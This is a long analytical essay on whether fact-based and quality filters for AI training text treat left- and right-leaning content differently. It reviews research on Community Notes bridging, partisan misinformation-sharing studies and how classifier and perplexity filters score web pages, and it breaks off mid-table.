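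Filtering articles by their site's score can wrongly remove a larger share of one side's accurate articles than the other's, even if every site's score is fair. This happens when a larger share of that side's accurate articles appears on low-rated sites. Measuring the difference requires checking individual articles.

Bhuiyan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment*, found that even experts differ over whether to judge the source or the article. They asked three climate scientists and three journalists to rate the same 50 articles about climate and the environment. The scientists put more weight on the article's accuracy and evidence, while the journalists put more weight on the publication's reputation. A score for a whole site is closer to the journalists' approach and is likely to miss a bad article in a respected newspaper.

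Rating services also have gaps in their coverage. *Are Fact-Checking Tools Helpful?* (2024) looked up 25 fact-checking sources in two of them, Media Bias/Fact Check and the Interactive Media Bias Chart, and found 11 in neither. The other 14 were all rated trustworthy or relatively trustworthy. Developers have to decide what to do with unrated sites, and dropping them would probably affect small and foreign publishers most.

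### Panels of ordinary people

Including people from both parties on a panel makes it easier to see whether a verdict depends on politics. *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021) compared the average ratings of liberals and conservatives on the same items. The two groups' averages correlated at 0.82 when raters did no research, and at 0.88 and 0.90 in two conditions where they looked at evidence. For the political items in one of the study's two collections, the correlation was 0.69 without research and 0.81 and 0.79 in the evidence conditions.

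Research also reduced the number of lay raters needed to predict a journalist's rating as well as another journalist could, from about 7.7 without research to 3.4 and 3.8 in the two research conditions. These results count against the idea that political judgments of accuracy are only partisan preference. However, two groups' ratings can correlate highly even if one group is consistently stricter, so the groups could still disagree about which items fall below a cut-off.

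A panel's measured accuracy also depends on which experts it is compared with. In the climate study by Bhuiyan and colleagues, the average of about 15 lay ratings correlated at 0.9 with the journalists' ratings but only 0.7 with the scientists'. Raters who were not Democrats disagreed with the experts more than Democrats did. Bhuiyan and colleagues chose climate because scientists largely agree about it, and they warn that the link between conservative positions and less credible information may not hold for other topics.

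Panels can be less useful when their members know each other's party. In *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation*, Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people to write notes about misleading political posts, first alone and then in pairs. Experts scored the notes for helpfulness from 0 to 10. Working together raised the average score by 0.76 points when partners did not know each other's party, but by only 0.16 when they did.

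With a simple average or majority vote, the larger political group can also outvote the smaller one. Bridging is an attempt to solve this problem.

### How Community Notes works

On X, volunteers write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. An algorithm determines which notes the public sees. On January 7, 2025, Meta announced its own version of this system and the end of its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States, according to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions.

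An early version of the system used a vote, and displayed a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the bridging algorithm that replaced it. (Birdwatch was the system's original name.) The algorithm predicts each rating, with 1 for helpful and 0 for not helpful, as a sum of four parts:

predicted rating = μ + i<sub>u</sub> + i<sub>n</sub> + (f<sub>u</sub> × f<sub>n</sub>)

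Here μ is the overall mean, reflecting how generous raters are. The rater term i<sub>u</sub> is higher for someone who rates most notes as helpful. The note term i<sub>n</sub> measures how helpful people find the note after allowing for their viewpoints. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint factor by the note's, which raises the predicted rating when the two have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs.

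The algorithm uses only the ratings, with no labels for who is on the left or the right. It adjusts all the numbers until its predictions are as close as possible to the actual ratings, so people who rate notes alike end up with similar factors. It also penalizes large numbers, five times as heavily for the mean, rater and note terms (0.15) as for the viewpoint factors (0.03). As a result, it attributes ratings to viewpoint where it can, and a note gets a high term of its own only if people with different viewpoints find it helpful.

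The original system displayed a note if the note's own term was at least 0.40, and labelled it "not helpful" if the term was −0.08 or lower. Notes in between needed more ratings.

Suppose 90 left-leaning and 10 right-leaning people rate two notes. The algorithm has given each left-leaning rater a factor of −1 and each right-leaning rater a factor of +1. The overall mean is 0.40, and every rater term is zero. The example ignores the penalties.

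| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | 90% | 100% |
| Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | 80% | 20% |
| All raters who find it helpful | 89% | 92% |
| Note's viewpoint factor | −0.05 | −0.40 |
| Note's own term | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Result under the 84% vote | Displayed | Displayed |
| Result under bridging | Displayed | Needs more ratings |

For note A, the predicted rating is 0.40 + 0 + 0.45 + (−1 × −0.05) = 0.90 for a left-leaning rater and 0.40 + 0 + 0.45 + (1 × −0.05) = 0.80 for a right-leaning one, which matches the table. In this simple case, a note's own term is the average of the two groups' rates minus the overall mean. For note B, that is (1.00 + 0.20) / 2 − 0.40 = 0.20. The 10 right-leaning raters together count as much as the 90 left-leaning ones, so note B fails even though it gets more votes.

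The algorithm then runs a second time without some of the raters. Raters are kept only if their early ratings matched the provisional results at least 66% of the time, and those who have written notes must meet further conditions. These rules removed about half of the raters. They keep out careless people, but they could also exclude someone who is often right when the consensus is wrong.

Wojcik and colleagues tested the results in a survey of 7,387 Twitter users. Notes chosen by this kind of algorithm made people 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post, while notes chosen by the 84% vote made them 22% less likely. Republicans found the algorithm's choices about 10 percentage points more helpful than the alternatives, and Democrats about three points. The survey measured how persuasive and popular the notes were, and a false note could score well on both measures. On accuracy, *Community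 Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) found that contributors' majority verdicts agreed with those of people citing professional fact-checks on 80.2% of the posts that both groups assessed.

### What bridging misses

The formula includes no measure of factual accuracy. Note B might be a biased attack on an accurate post or an accurate correction of a falsehood that most right-leaning raters firmly believe. The ratings and the result would be the same either way. A falsehood that the left firmly believed could escape correction in the same way, and a mistaken note that appealed to both camps could be displayed.

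The publication record fits this concern. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, fitted the same basic formula to 212.9 million ratings from X. The platform had published 27.2% of notes about scams and fraud, but only 7.4% of those about elections and 6.7% of those about immigration. Worse writing in notes about politics may explain some of this gap. But *Community Notes* (2025) warns that bridging may neglect contentious claims that are verifiably true or false. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) also observes that polarizing posts seem less likely to get notes that achieve consensus.

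People can also disagree along lines other than left and right. Andreou and Sirivianos found a second division among raters, which they interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies and the mainstream press. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided raters politically, X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little division on the second measure, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful. But a note about vaccines can win support from both parties and go unpublished because people who distrust health agencies reject it.

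Small language communities face a more basic problem, which is a shortage of ratings. Notes in Greek had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 across all languages. X published 7.76% of the Greek notes, compared with 10.85% of notes overall, but this gap disappeared when Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings.

Published notes can also disappear later. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that disappearance was strongly associated with posts on high-stakes topics. Organised campaigns may cause some of these disappearances. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote down a note that refuted one of its claims. The note had reached "helpful" status in about three hours and lost it after about a day.

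For these reasons, a developer should not assume that a post without a note is true. Juncosa and colleagues report that only 13.55% of posts with at least one proposed note ever display a note. The missing notes could also hide a real difference between the parties if firm believers on one side block more corrections than those on the other.

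## Is false information unevenly shared across parties?

On American social media, conservatives share more false or unreliable material than liberals do, and the gap remains when politically mixed panels, or even Republicans alone, rate the material. The size of the gap depends heavily on the platform, the topic and the definition of misinformation. The figures measure what people share, while a filter for training text works on web pages, so they can't simply serve as base rates for the filter.

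### Suspended accounts and unreliable links

Republican politicians have long complained that social media companies punish conservatives more than liberals. Mohsen Mosleh of the Oxford Internet Institute and four co-authors examined that complaint in *Nature*. *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh 2024) describes a random sample of 9,000 Twitter users, drawn from 100,000 who had posted election hashtags in October 2020. Half the sample had used #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021 Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group, a ratio of 4.4 to one.

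The researchers looked at the news sites these users had linked to in the month before the election. They chose 60 sites, the 20 with the highest volume in each of three categories (mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake news). Eight professional fact-checkers rated how trustworthy each site was. Since many conservatives distrust fact-checkers, a politically balanced panel of laypeople also rated the sites. The panel had 970 members, according to the libertarian magazine Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* By the panel's ratings, the median user in the Trump group had shared four times as many links to low-quality sites as the median user in the Biden group. The Trump group still shared far more of these links when the researchers counted only the Republican panellists' ratings.

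Liberal bias in the labels probably doesn't explain the Republican-only result, because the balanced panel gave fairly high ratings to two right-leaning outlets, the *New York Post* and the *Daily Mail*. I worry more about the list of sites.

The panellists rated only the 60 sites the researchers showed them. If the lists used for the "fake news" category covered right-wing sites more fully than left-wing ones, choosing different raters would not correct this. Some panellists may also have given sites low ratings because they had never heard of them. Two of the lowest-rated sites, Before It's News and Real News Right Now, are little known.

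In a passage quoted in Techdirt's *Researchers Confirm*, the team also simulated a neutral policy under which every link to a low-quality site carries a 1% chance of suspension, whoever posts it. This policy would suspend 2.41 times as many users from the Trump group as from the Biden group. The results were equivalent when the team used the experts' ratings instead of the lay panel's.

The ratio of simulated suspensions need not match the ratio of low-quality links, and it depends on how many links users share. After n low-quality links, a user's chance of suspension is 1 − 0.99<sup>n</sup>. Someone with 10 such links has a 9.6% chance and someone with 40 has a 33% chance, about 3.5 times as high. With 100 and 400 links, the chances are 63% and 98%, only about 1.5 times as high.

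Twitter's actual ratio of 4.4 was well above the simulated 2.41, but this doesn't prove bias, because the 1% figure is arbitrary and Twitter also suspended accounts for reasons other than links. For instance, accounts in the Trump group were estimated to be more likely to be bots. The simulation shows that a neutral rule would have produced a gap, as in case A, but not that Twitter's own rule was neutral. Mosleh says that the analyses do not rule out bias.

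Techdirt, a technology blog, went further and concluded that moderation targets dangerous falsehoods, not ideology. *New Studies Shed Light on Misinformation, News Consumption, and Content Moderation* (Iyer, 2024) reproduces a chart from the study that gives this some support. According to its caption, political orientation was "not a unique predictor" of suspension, meaning that it added little to the prediction once the researchers knew other things about a user. But nobody outside Twitter knows why it suspended each account, and politics and link-sharing were so closely related in this sample that their effects are hard to separate.

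Mosleh and his co-authors found the same association between conservatism and low-quality sharing in seven other datasets from Twitter, Facebook and survey experiments, covering 2016 to 2023. In one, a survey experiment in 16 countries, conservatives shared clearly false claims more often than liberals did, but the claims were all about COVID-19. David Rand, one of the co-authors, cautions that the Twitter users they studied do not represent Americans in general, and that the pattern may be specific to that period.

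### Whose posts get Community Notes

Site ratings can't show whether a particular post was false, and most posts contain no link. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, avoided both problems by using Community Notes, which publishes a note only when raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. They collected 218,382 English-language notes that volunteers proposed on posts from January 2023 to June 2024.

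| | Democrats' posts | Republicans' posts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of proposed notes | 40% | 60% |
| Proposed notes that reached "helpful" status | 6.8% | 10.4% |
| Number of helpful notes | 5,911 | 13,658 |
| Share of helpful notes | 30% | 70% |

Republicans' posts received 2.3 times as many helpful notes as Democrats' posts. About half of this gap arose because users proposed 1.5 times as many notes on Republicans' posts, and the rest because those notes were about 1.5 times as likely to be rated helpful. After adjusting for topic and for the poster's verification, followers and volume of posts, Renault and colleagues found that a note on a Republican's post still had 63% higher odds of being rated helpful.

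The gap varied by topic. Republicans' posts received 81.9% of the helpful notes about health but 63.7% of those about the economy. Politics (73.3%) and science (68.8%) were in between. A single base rate for "the right" would hide these differences. A developer who filters medical pages should expect a different imbalance from one who filters pages about taxes.

Renault and colleagues checked whether their result could simply reflect a larger number of Republicans on X. They drew a random sample of 474,394 English posts containing the word "the" and estimated each poster's party from the political accounts they followed. Democrats still posted more than Republicans, although the Republican share had grown considerably since Elon Musk bought the platform.

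This comparison is slightly uneven. For the notes, the researchers used two methods based on users' social connections and a language model that read users' recent posts, and required at least two of the three to agree. For the background sample, they used only one of the connection methods. With that method alone, the ratio of helpful notes falls from 2.3 to 1.7, which is still a large gap. Counting posts also leaves out how many people saw each one, and a post with more readers has more chances to attract a note.

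Another objection is that people tend to write notes on the other side's posts, so an excess of Democratic writers would produce an excess of notes on Republicans. Renault and colleagues reply that bridging should reject many of these partisan notes, which would make the Republican share smaller among notes rated helpful than among proposed notes. Instead, the share rose from 60% of proposed notes to 70% of those rated helpful.

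Bridging is a good answer to the charge that Democrats write frivolous notes, but a weaker one to the problem of missing notes, because it can reject a bad note but can't supply a good one nobody wrote. If few Republicans volunteer, more of the Democrats' false posts may go unchallenged. The success rates also depend on the quality of the notes. Volunteers proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts, and only 13 were rated helpful. Many weak notes on one famous account lower the Democrats' rate without showing much about how often Democrats post falsehoods.

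Raters in each party may also differ in how readily they admit their own side's mistakes. Suppose each party's posts attract 1,000 accurate notes, and everyone supports the notes about the other party. If Republicans accept half of the notes about their own side and Democrats accept a third, bridging might publish 500 notes on Republicans and 333 on Democrats. The ratio would again be 1.5, even though the parties were equally accurate. Renault and colleagues say that their result "cannot be attributed to political bias on the part of raters". That claim is too strong, because bridging gives each camp something close to a veto over which notes are published.

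Published notes seem to be accurate, at least on one topic. MIT Sloan's *Online content moderation* cites a study in which notes about COVID-19 vaccines matched expert judgment about 97.5% of the time.

### How the choice of news items changes the answer

Whether one side is more reluctant to admit its mistakes is partly a question about belief. Researchers usually study belief by showing people true and false headlines, and the results depend heavily on which headlines they pick.

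*Truth and Bias, Left and Right* (Clemm von Hohenberg, 2023) shows that the measured gap between parties can depend on which headlines participants judge. It reanalysed an earlier experiment in which Clinton supporters were better than Trump supporters at telling true headlines from false ones. The experiment used 24 headlines, half of them true, with equal numbers favouring each party. Clemm von Hohenberg repeated the analysis 500 times on the same participants' answers, each time using a random 16 of the headlines with the same balance. Clinton supporters were significantly better in only 49.2% of these subsets. The rest showed no significant gap, or even a gap in the opposite direction.

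For his own experiment, he tried to draw a representative sample of the news. He gathered 775,282 items from Google News and 710 from three fact-checking sites, all from October 2019 to May 2020, and drew 40 political items at random from each collection. Of the 80 items, 49 were true and 31 false. Then 1,393 Americans each read eight of them and rated their accuracy from 0 to 6.

In Clemm von Hohenberg's study, conservatives were worse at telling true items from false ones. The model predicted that extremely liberal respondents would rate true items 1.13 points above false ones, against 0.6 points for extremely conservative respondents. But liberals were more swayed by whether an item suited their politics, while the most conservative respondents showed no detectable preference for items that suited theirs. Both differences were modest. If liberals also protect their own side more when they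 rate Community Notes, the veto problem on X would make Democrats look more accurate than they are, though the study did not examine Community Notes.

The false items in his sample suited conservatives more often than the true ones did. When he drew more politically balanced subsets, both differences tended to disappear. A balanced set is better for comparing how people think, while a realistic set, if it really is realistic, is better for predicting how many falsehoods they will believe.

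That condition is hard to meet. All 31 false items came from the fact-checkers' archives, so the fact-checkers' choices also determined which way the falsehoods leaned. The 39% of items that were false is not an estimate of how much news is false, because the study took 40 items from each collection despite their very different sizes. *Republican-aligned actors issued nearly three-quarters of fact-checked 2024 election hoaxes* (Petrova, 2026) has the same weakness, since it covers only the hoaxes that fact-checkers picked.

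### A few heavy sharers, on both sides

Most people in either party share very little false news. In *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media*, Twitter users shared links from false-news domains 43 times less often than links from real ones. Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, matched accounts to 664,391 registered American voters and found that 2,107 of them, about 0.3%, shared 80% of the fake news during the 2020 election. Republicans, women and older adults were overrepresented among them. A party's total can therefore reflect the behavior of a few hundred heavy sharers more than that of its typical supporter.

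Concentration also makes the results sensitive to sampling. *How Twitter data sampling biases U.S. voter behavior characterizations* shows that the share of accounts spreading low-credibility links depends on how researchers select the accounts. Mosleh and his co-authors selected users who posted campaign hashtags, and these users are probably more partisan than most.

Partisanship predicts sharing links to low-quality sites on the left as well as the right. In *Right and left, partisanship predicts (asymmetric) vulnerability to misinformation*, Nikolov, Flammini and Menczer (2020) took 15,056 accounts active in June 2017 and compared how partisan each user's news sources were with the fraction of the user's links that went to low-quality sites. The correlation was 0.69 among right-leaning users and 0.64 among left-leaning ones. In a regression that also accounted for echo chambers, the association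 with partisanship was clearly stronger on the right (0.651 against 0.435).

These correlations understate the difference between the two sides, because Nikolov and colleagues kept only users who had shared at least one low-quality link. That removed 30% of the active left-leaning users but only 5% of the right-leaning ones. So although the study found that strong partisans on the left share more low-quality links than moderates do, it doesn't show that left and right share them equally.

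Studies of exposure and belief show a similar pattern. *Partisan asymmetries in exposure to misinformation* (Rao, Morstatter and Lerman, 2022) found that conservatives were more likely both to see and to share misinformation about COVID-19, so differences in exposure may explain some of the gap in sharing. A companion post, *Misinformation is a problem for political extremes, more so for conservatives*, adds that liberals who encountered hardline liberal content also saw more misinformation. Iyer summarises a study of 139 news stories in which people at both ideological extremes were more likely than moderates to believe the false ones.

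### Smaller gaps in Germany and Britain

*Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* (Lasser, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2022) compared the news links shared by politicians in three countries from 2016 to early 2022. It counted a link as untrustworthy if NewsGuard gave the site fewer than 60 points out of 100.

| Country | Main party of the right | Main party of the left | Ratio |
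|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Republicans, 3.86% | Democrats, 0.43% | 9.1 |
| Germany | CDU/CSU, 0.18% | SPD, 0.03% | 6.3 |
| United Kingdom | Conservatives, 0.25% | Labour, 0.05% | 4.7 |

The ratios are large everywhere, but in Germany and Britain both rates being compared are very small. Of every 10,000 links the German conservatives posted, about 18 went to untrustworthy sites, compared with about three for the Social Democrats. The main conservative party in each of these countries had a lower rate than the American Democrats. NewsGuard covered only 145 German-language sites, compared with 6,860 English ones, although the 145 accounted for more than half of the German politicians' links.

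In the United States, the share of Republicans' links that were untrustworthy rose from 2.4% in 2016–2018 to 5.5% in 2020–2022, while the share for Democrats stayed at 0.4%. A filter that kept removing links in the proportions that were right in 2017 would have looked too lenient on Republicans by 2021.

Germany's far-right AfD had a higher rate than the Republicans in both periods, 8.3% and then 6.4%. This suggests that "left" and "right" may be the wrong groups to compare. *When Do Parties Lie?* (Törnberg and Chueri, 2025) tested this idea on 32 million tweets by members of parliament in 26 countries between 2017 and 2022. It scored 177 parties by the factual reliability of the sites their politicians linked to, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check and a Wikipedia list of fake news sites.

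Right-wing populist parties linked to the least reliable sites. The combination made a significant difference, but populism alone did not, and neither did position on the left–right scale among parties that were not populist. When Törnberg and Chueri sorted parties into families, the radical right had the lowest score, although its difference from ordinary conservative parties was not statistically significant. They also had a coder judge 250 articles without seeing the ratings, and most of those from low-rated sites contained misleading or false information.

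Evidence from France suggests that sharing false information isn't limited to the radical right. *Reconstruction of the socio-semantic dynamics of political activist Twitter networks* traced links to fake news during the 2017 presidential campaign. The community around François Fillon, the mainstream conservative candidate, made 50.75% of the shares, compared with 22.21% for Marine Le Pen's far-right community and 0.43% for the Socialist Benoît Hamon's. These totals don't adjust for the size of each community.

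An auditor may find that the right's average reliability describes few of its publications. If unreliable pages are concentrated on the radical right, a filter can remove the correct share of right-wing pages overall but still remove too many from mainstream conservatives and too few from the radical right.

### Disputes over what counts as misinformation

The main objection to this research, as Reason puts it, is that misinformation is "a vague, subjective, and highly contested category" that can serve as cover for bias. Academic definitions are indeed broad. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* counts incomplete information and half-truths as misinformation, along with outright falsehoods, and notes that researchers still disagree about the standard for judging truth.

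Some of the lists include sites for reasons other than accuracy. The one that Nikolov and colleagues used has categories for "extreme bias" and "hate speech", which together account for 54% of the low-quality labels on the links they counted, while "fake news" accounts for 6%. *How Twitter data sampling biases U.S. voter behavior characterizations* likewise treats hyper-partisan sites as low-credibility. If a list includes sites because they are very partisan, we should expect very partisan people to link to them more. A developer who used such a list as a factuality filter would remove some pages for their politics or tone.

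Lay panels answer part of this objection, because Republicans and Democrats largely agree about the worst sites. The sites in the middle matter more for a filter, and the choice of cut-off determines which of them stay in the corpus. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* (Mosleh, Allen and Rand, 2025) uses combined expert ratings of 11,520 sites on a scale from 0 to 1. Infowars is near 0, Breitbart near 0.25, Fox News and the *Daily Mail* near 0.5, and the *Guardian* and the *New York Times* near 0.75. A filter that removes only the sites near 0 and 0.25 keeps Fox News. If the developer also removes the sites near 0.5, the corpus loses some of the most widely read conservative outlets in the United States and Britain but keeps their best-known liberal counterparts.

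### From shared links to training text

Studies of sharing count how often people share false articles, which can differ from how many false articles a training corpus contains. Suppose each side publishes 1,000 political articles and 50 of them are false. If people share each false right-leaning article 40 times and each false left-leaning one 10 times, researchers will count 2,000 shares of false articles on the right and 500 on the left, even though 5% of each side's articles are false. Developers usually remove duplicates, so an article that a few heavy sharers posted thousands of times may appear in the corpus once.

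The studies also classify people by their politics. An audit of a filter has to classify documents instead, and an unreliable health site is not right-leaning just because a conservative links to it.

Social media may be a poor guide to the web for other reasons. Mosleh, Allen and Rand looked at more than 10 million posts on seven platforms in January 2024, and found much lower-quality news on right-leaning platforms such as Gab and Truth Social than on left-leaning ones such as Bluesky and Mastodon. They warn against generalising from X alone, and generalising to a crawl of the whole web is riskier still. When reputable news sites block AI crawlers, unreliable pages could also become more common in a corpus than in people's feeds.

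A corpus built from popular links would be closer to what these studies measure. It would contain mostly reliable news, because people share far more of it. But popularity would be a bad filter for quality. On all seven platforms, a user's posts with low-quality links attracted more engagement than the same user's posts with high-quality links. The difference in engagement between the lowest- and highest-quality sites was about 7%.

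Some evidence concerns what publishers produce rather than what people share. Clemm von Hohenberg cites earlier research in which more than 90% of articles from "fake news" sites before the 2016 election favoured Trump. He also describes how teenagers in Macedonia who wrote false stories for money came to target Trump supporters because stories for Bernie Sanders's supporters did less well. If demand shapes supply in this way, the sharing gap probably extends to web pages. An auditor of American political text therefore shouldn't assume equal base rates of false information across parties, particularly for pages about health.

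She shouldn't copy the ratios either, because the gap in removal rates depends on the difference between the base rates. If every link to an untrustworthy site shared by members of Congress led to a false page, and every other link led to a true one, the Republican base rate would be nine times the Democratic one but only 3.4 percentage points higher. The filter in case A would then have a removal rate about 2.7 points higher for Republicans' pages than for Democrats'. With the figures for Germany's two main parties, the gap would be about a tenth of a point. If an actual filter's removal rate were 20 points higher for the right, the base rates would have to differ by about 26 points to account for it.

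## What do quality filters remove from training text?

Quality filters mostly remove pages whose style or subject differs from the text that developers chose as a model of good writing. Whether a page is true has little direct effect on its score. If a filter removes a larger share of one political side's pages, a higher rate of false pages on that side can explain the difference only if the filter removes false pages more often than true ones.

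### How three kinds of filter score a page

OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 was a classifier trained on reference text. To rebuild it, Gururangan and colleagues gathered 240 million words of text presumed to be good, a third each from Wikipedia, books, and web pages that were popular on the forum site Reddit. For contrast, they used 240 million words from a random sample of Common Crawl. Words and word pairs that are more common in the reference text get positive weights, and those more common in the random sample get negative ones. The filter adds up the weights for a page to get a total, z, and turns it into a score between 0 and 1:

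score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>)

Suppose "according to" has a weight of 0.8, "the committee" 0.5 and "lol" −2.0. If we ignore all other words, a page containing the first two has a z of 1.3 and a score of 0.79. Adding "lol" lowers z to −0.7 and the score to 0.33. A page that reports a committee's vote gets the same score whether or not the vote took place.

A perplexity filter measures how well a small language model can predict the page. CCNet, a program for cleaning Common Crawl, uses a model trained on Wikipedia that predicts each word from the four before it. If the model gives the L words of a page the probabilities p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>L</sub>, then:

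perplexity = (p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>L</sub>)<sup>−1/L</sup>

A four-word text has a perplexity of 100 if two of its words have a probability of 1 in 10 and two have a probability of 1 in 1,000. A developer might keep only the third of pages with the lowest perplexity. Slang and rare names raise perplexity, and a surprising fact can raise it as much as a surprising falsehood.

Many newer corpora rely on an "educational value" classifier. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, describe how this works for FineWeb-Edu, a popular set of filtered web text. Its developers had Llama 3, a large language model, rate a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then trained a much smaller model to reproduce these ratings, because running Llama 3 on the whole web would cost too much. The filter usually keeps pages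 that score at least 3.

Filters can disagree even when they use the same reference text. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) compared a classifier with a perplexity filter, both trained on Wikipedia. Across 50 topics, the correlation between their average scores was only 0.38.

### Whether any filter checks facts

None of these three methods checks claims against outside sources. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), which describes a recent filtering system, acknowledges that the system does not verify facts and may keep misinformation from the original crawl.

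The survey *Factuality of Large Language Models* (2024) lists two automatic alternatives to checking text by hand: selecting pages that resemble a high-quality corpus and repeating documents from the most reliable sources. *Truthful AI* (2021) had similarly proposed giving more weight to textbooks, academic papers and legal texts, and also suggested including text annotated for how truthful it is. Weighting by source has the same weakness as rating whole sites, because it treats a false claim in a textbook as good text.

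The filter in JoyAI-LLM Flash comes closer to testing for truth because it scores each document for factual accuracy. But a model produces the score, and that model may rate false claims as accurate if they were common in its own training text.

### School newspapers and unreliable news

Gururangan and colleagues ran their copy of the GPT-3 filter on about 910,000 articles published between 2010 and 2019 in 1,410 American high school newspapers. They matched each school to census and election data for its area. Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher. Each effect was small. The average score was about one percentage point higher where home values were twice as high, or where the share of the population living in urban areas was 14 points higher. Together, the factors explained about 14% of the variation between schools.

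Scores were also lower in Republican counties. When the researchers added the 2016 presidential vote to their analysis, a Republican vote share 20 points higher was associated with a score about 2.3 points lower, and the effects of home values and rural location were no longer significant. They consider wealth and geography a more plausible explanation than the politics of the students' parents, but the data can't separate these explanations because rural and Republican areas overlap so much. Coming from a Republican county also doesn't make a school newspaper right-leaning, since much of its content is about sports and school events.

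A text's subject affected its score far more than place did. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. The filter also gave essays from an English-language exam an average score of 0.74 if the question was about advertising, but 0.05 if it was about travelling in a group. Its scores correlated only weakly with the examiners' marks (0.12).

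The reference text could also introduce a political preference. In 2016, 43% of Reddit users called themselves liberal and 19% conservative. The largest sources in an open copy of the Reddit-based collection include the *Guardian*, the *New York Times* and HuffPost. The *Daily Mail* is the main right-leaning outlet in the top ten. If left-leaning outlets have a characteristic vocabulary, a classifier trained on this collection could learn some of it.

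Reliable and unreliable news outlets get similar quality scores. The distribution of scores for 9,900 articles from outlets rated high for factual reporting did not differ significantly from that for 7,700 articles from outlets rated low (p = 0.085). An article claiming that the German government was starving unvaccinated people to death scored 0.93, while a cheerful interview with a graduating student scored 0.001.

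The result is just short of significance, so there may be a real difference, but with this many articles it can't be large. If the test used all of them, the p-value implies that at any cut-off, the shares of reliable and unreliable articles that pass differ by no more than about two percentage points.

This limits how much of a political gap accuracy could explain. If error rates are equal on both sides, the gap in removal rates is the difference in base rates times c − f, where c is the catch rate and f is the false removal rate. If c − f is 0.02, a 10-point difference in base rates produces a gap of only 0.2 points. The true value of c − f may be larger, because unreliable outlets also publish true articles. If 30% of their articles and 2% of the reliable outlets' articles are false, c − f could be about 0.07, which would still produce a gap of 0.7 points. A filter like this that removed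 5% of one side's pages and 10% of the other's would be slanted, even if nobody intended it.

GPT-3 dates from 2020, so the result may not hold for newer filters. An educational classifier, for example, could be better at rejecting conspiracy sites because few of them resemble teaching material.

### Occupations, topics and encyclopedic style

Lucy and colleagues extended this work to the wider web. They found 10.3 million websites with a page describing who runs them, extracted the owners' interests, occupations and locations, and ran ten filters on another page from each site. In one simulation, they removed the lowest-scoring 10% of pages. If scores didn't vary by group, each group would lose about 10% of its pages. The copy of GPT-3's filter removed 33% of home inspectors' pages and 24% of realtors'. When they kept only the top 10%, the same filter kept 38% of news correspondents' pages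 and 37% of game developers'.

The topics a filter favoured depended on its reference text and method. In a simulation that kept the top-scoring 10% of pages, a classifier trained on pages linked from Reddit kept 32% of pages from news and media sites. A classifier trained on Wikipedia favoured research and university sites most, keeping 26% of their pages. The Wikipedia perplexity filter kept 19% of pages from sites about God and church, almost twice the average.

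Some of these groups probably differ in their politics, but Lucy and colleagues did not measure the lean of the pages. The results for religious sites show that a Wikipedia-based filter does not always disadvantage conservative subjects, so it is risky to guess at a filter's effects. Organisations also did not score higher than individuals, though the researchers had expected them to because organisations can afford editors.

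Topic and style usually vary together, so it is hard to tell which one a filter responds to. To separate the two, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model rewrite 100,000 documents in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information. The documents came from FineWeb, the larger collection that FineWeb-Edu was drawn from. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and scores from two Nvidia classifiers rose by 0.41 and 0.43. At the usual cut-off of 3, the FineWeb-Edu classifier would have rejected 6% to 7% of the documents in their original form but accepted the rewritten versions. Average scores rose in all 26 subject areas tested.

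Some of this increase may be deserved, since a well-organised page can be more useful for learning. But the rewriting model had instructions to preserve the content, so a page with a false claim would normally keep the claim and still get a better score. A propagandist could easily use a language model to raise a page's score in this way, and Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn of such manipulation.

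Part of the problem is the language model that supplied the ratings. When three people rated each of 100 documents by the same criteria, their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. The researchers had picked documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the typical difference is probably smaller.

### Perplexity and political parties

There is some direct evidence about perplexity and politics, though it comes from large language models and not from filters. In *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, Lerner and Yvon (2026) measured how well ten models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families predicted party manifestos and parliamentary speeches in 37 languages. Half were base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants.

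The researchers matched party manifestos in ten languages for length, then ranked five party families in each language by how predictable their texts were. The most predictable family received four points and the least predictable none, so equal treatment would give every family an average of 2.0.

| Party family | Average points, range across five base models |
|---|---|
| Social democratic | 3.0–3.3 |
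| Conservative | 2.4–2.6 |
| Socialist and other left | 1.8–2.2 |
| Liberal | 1.6–1.9 |
| Nationalist and radical right | 0.4–0.7 |

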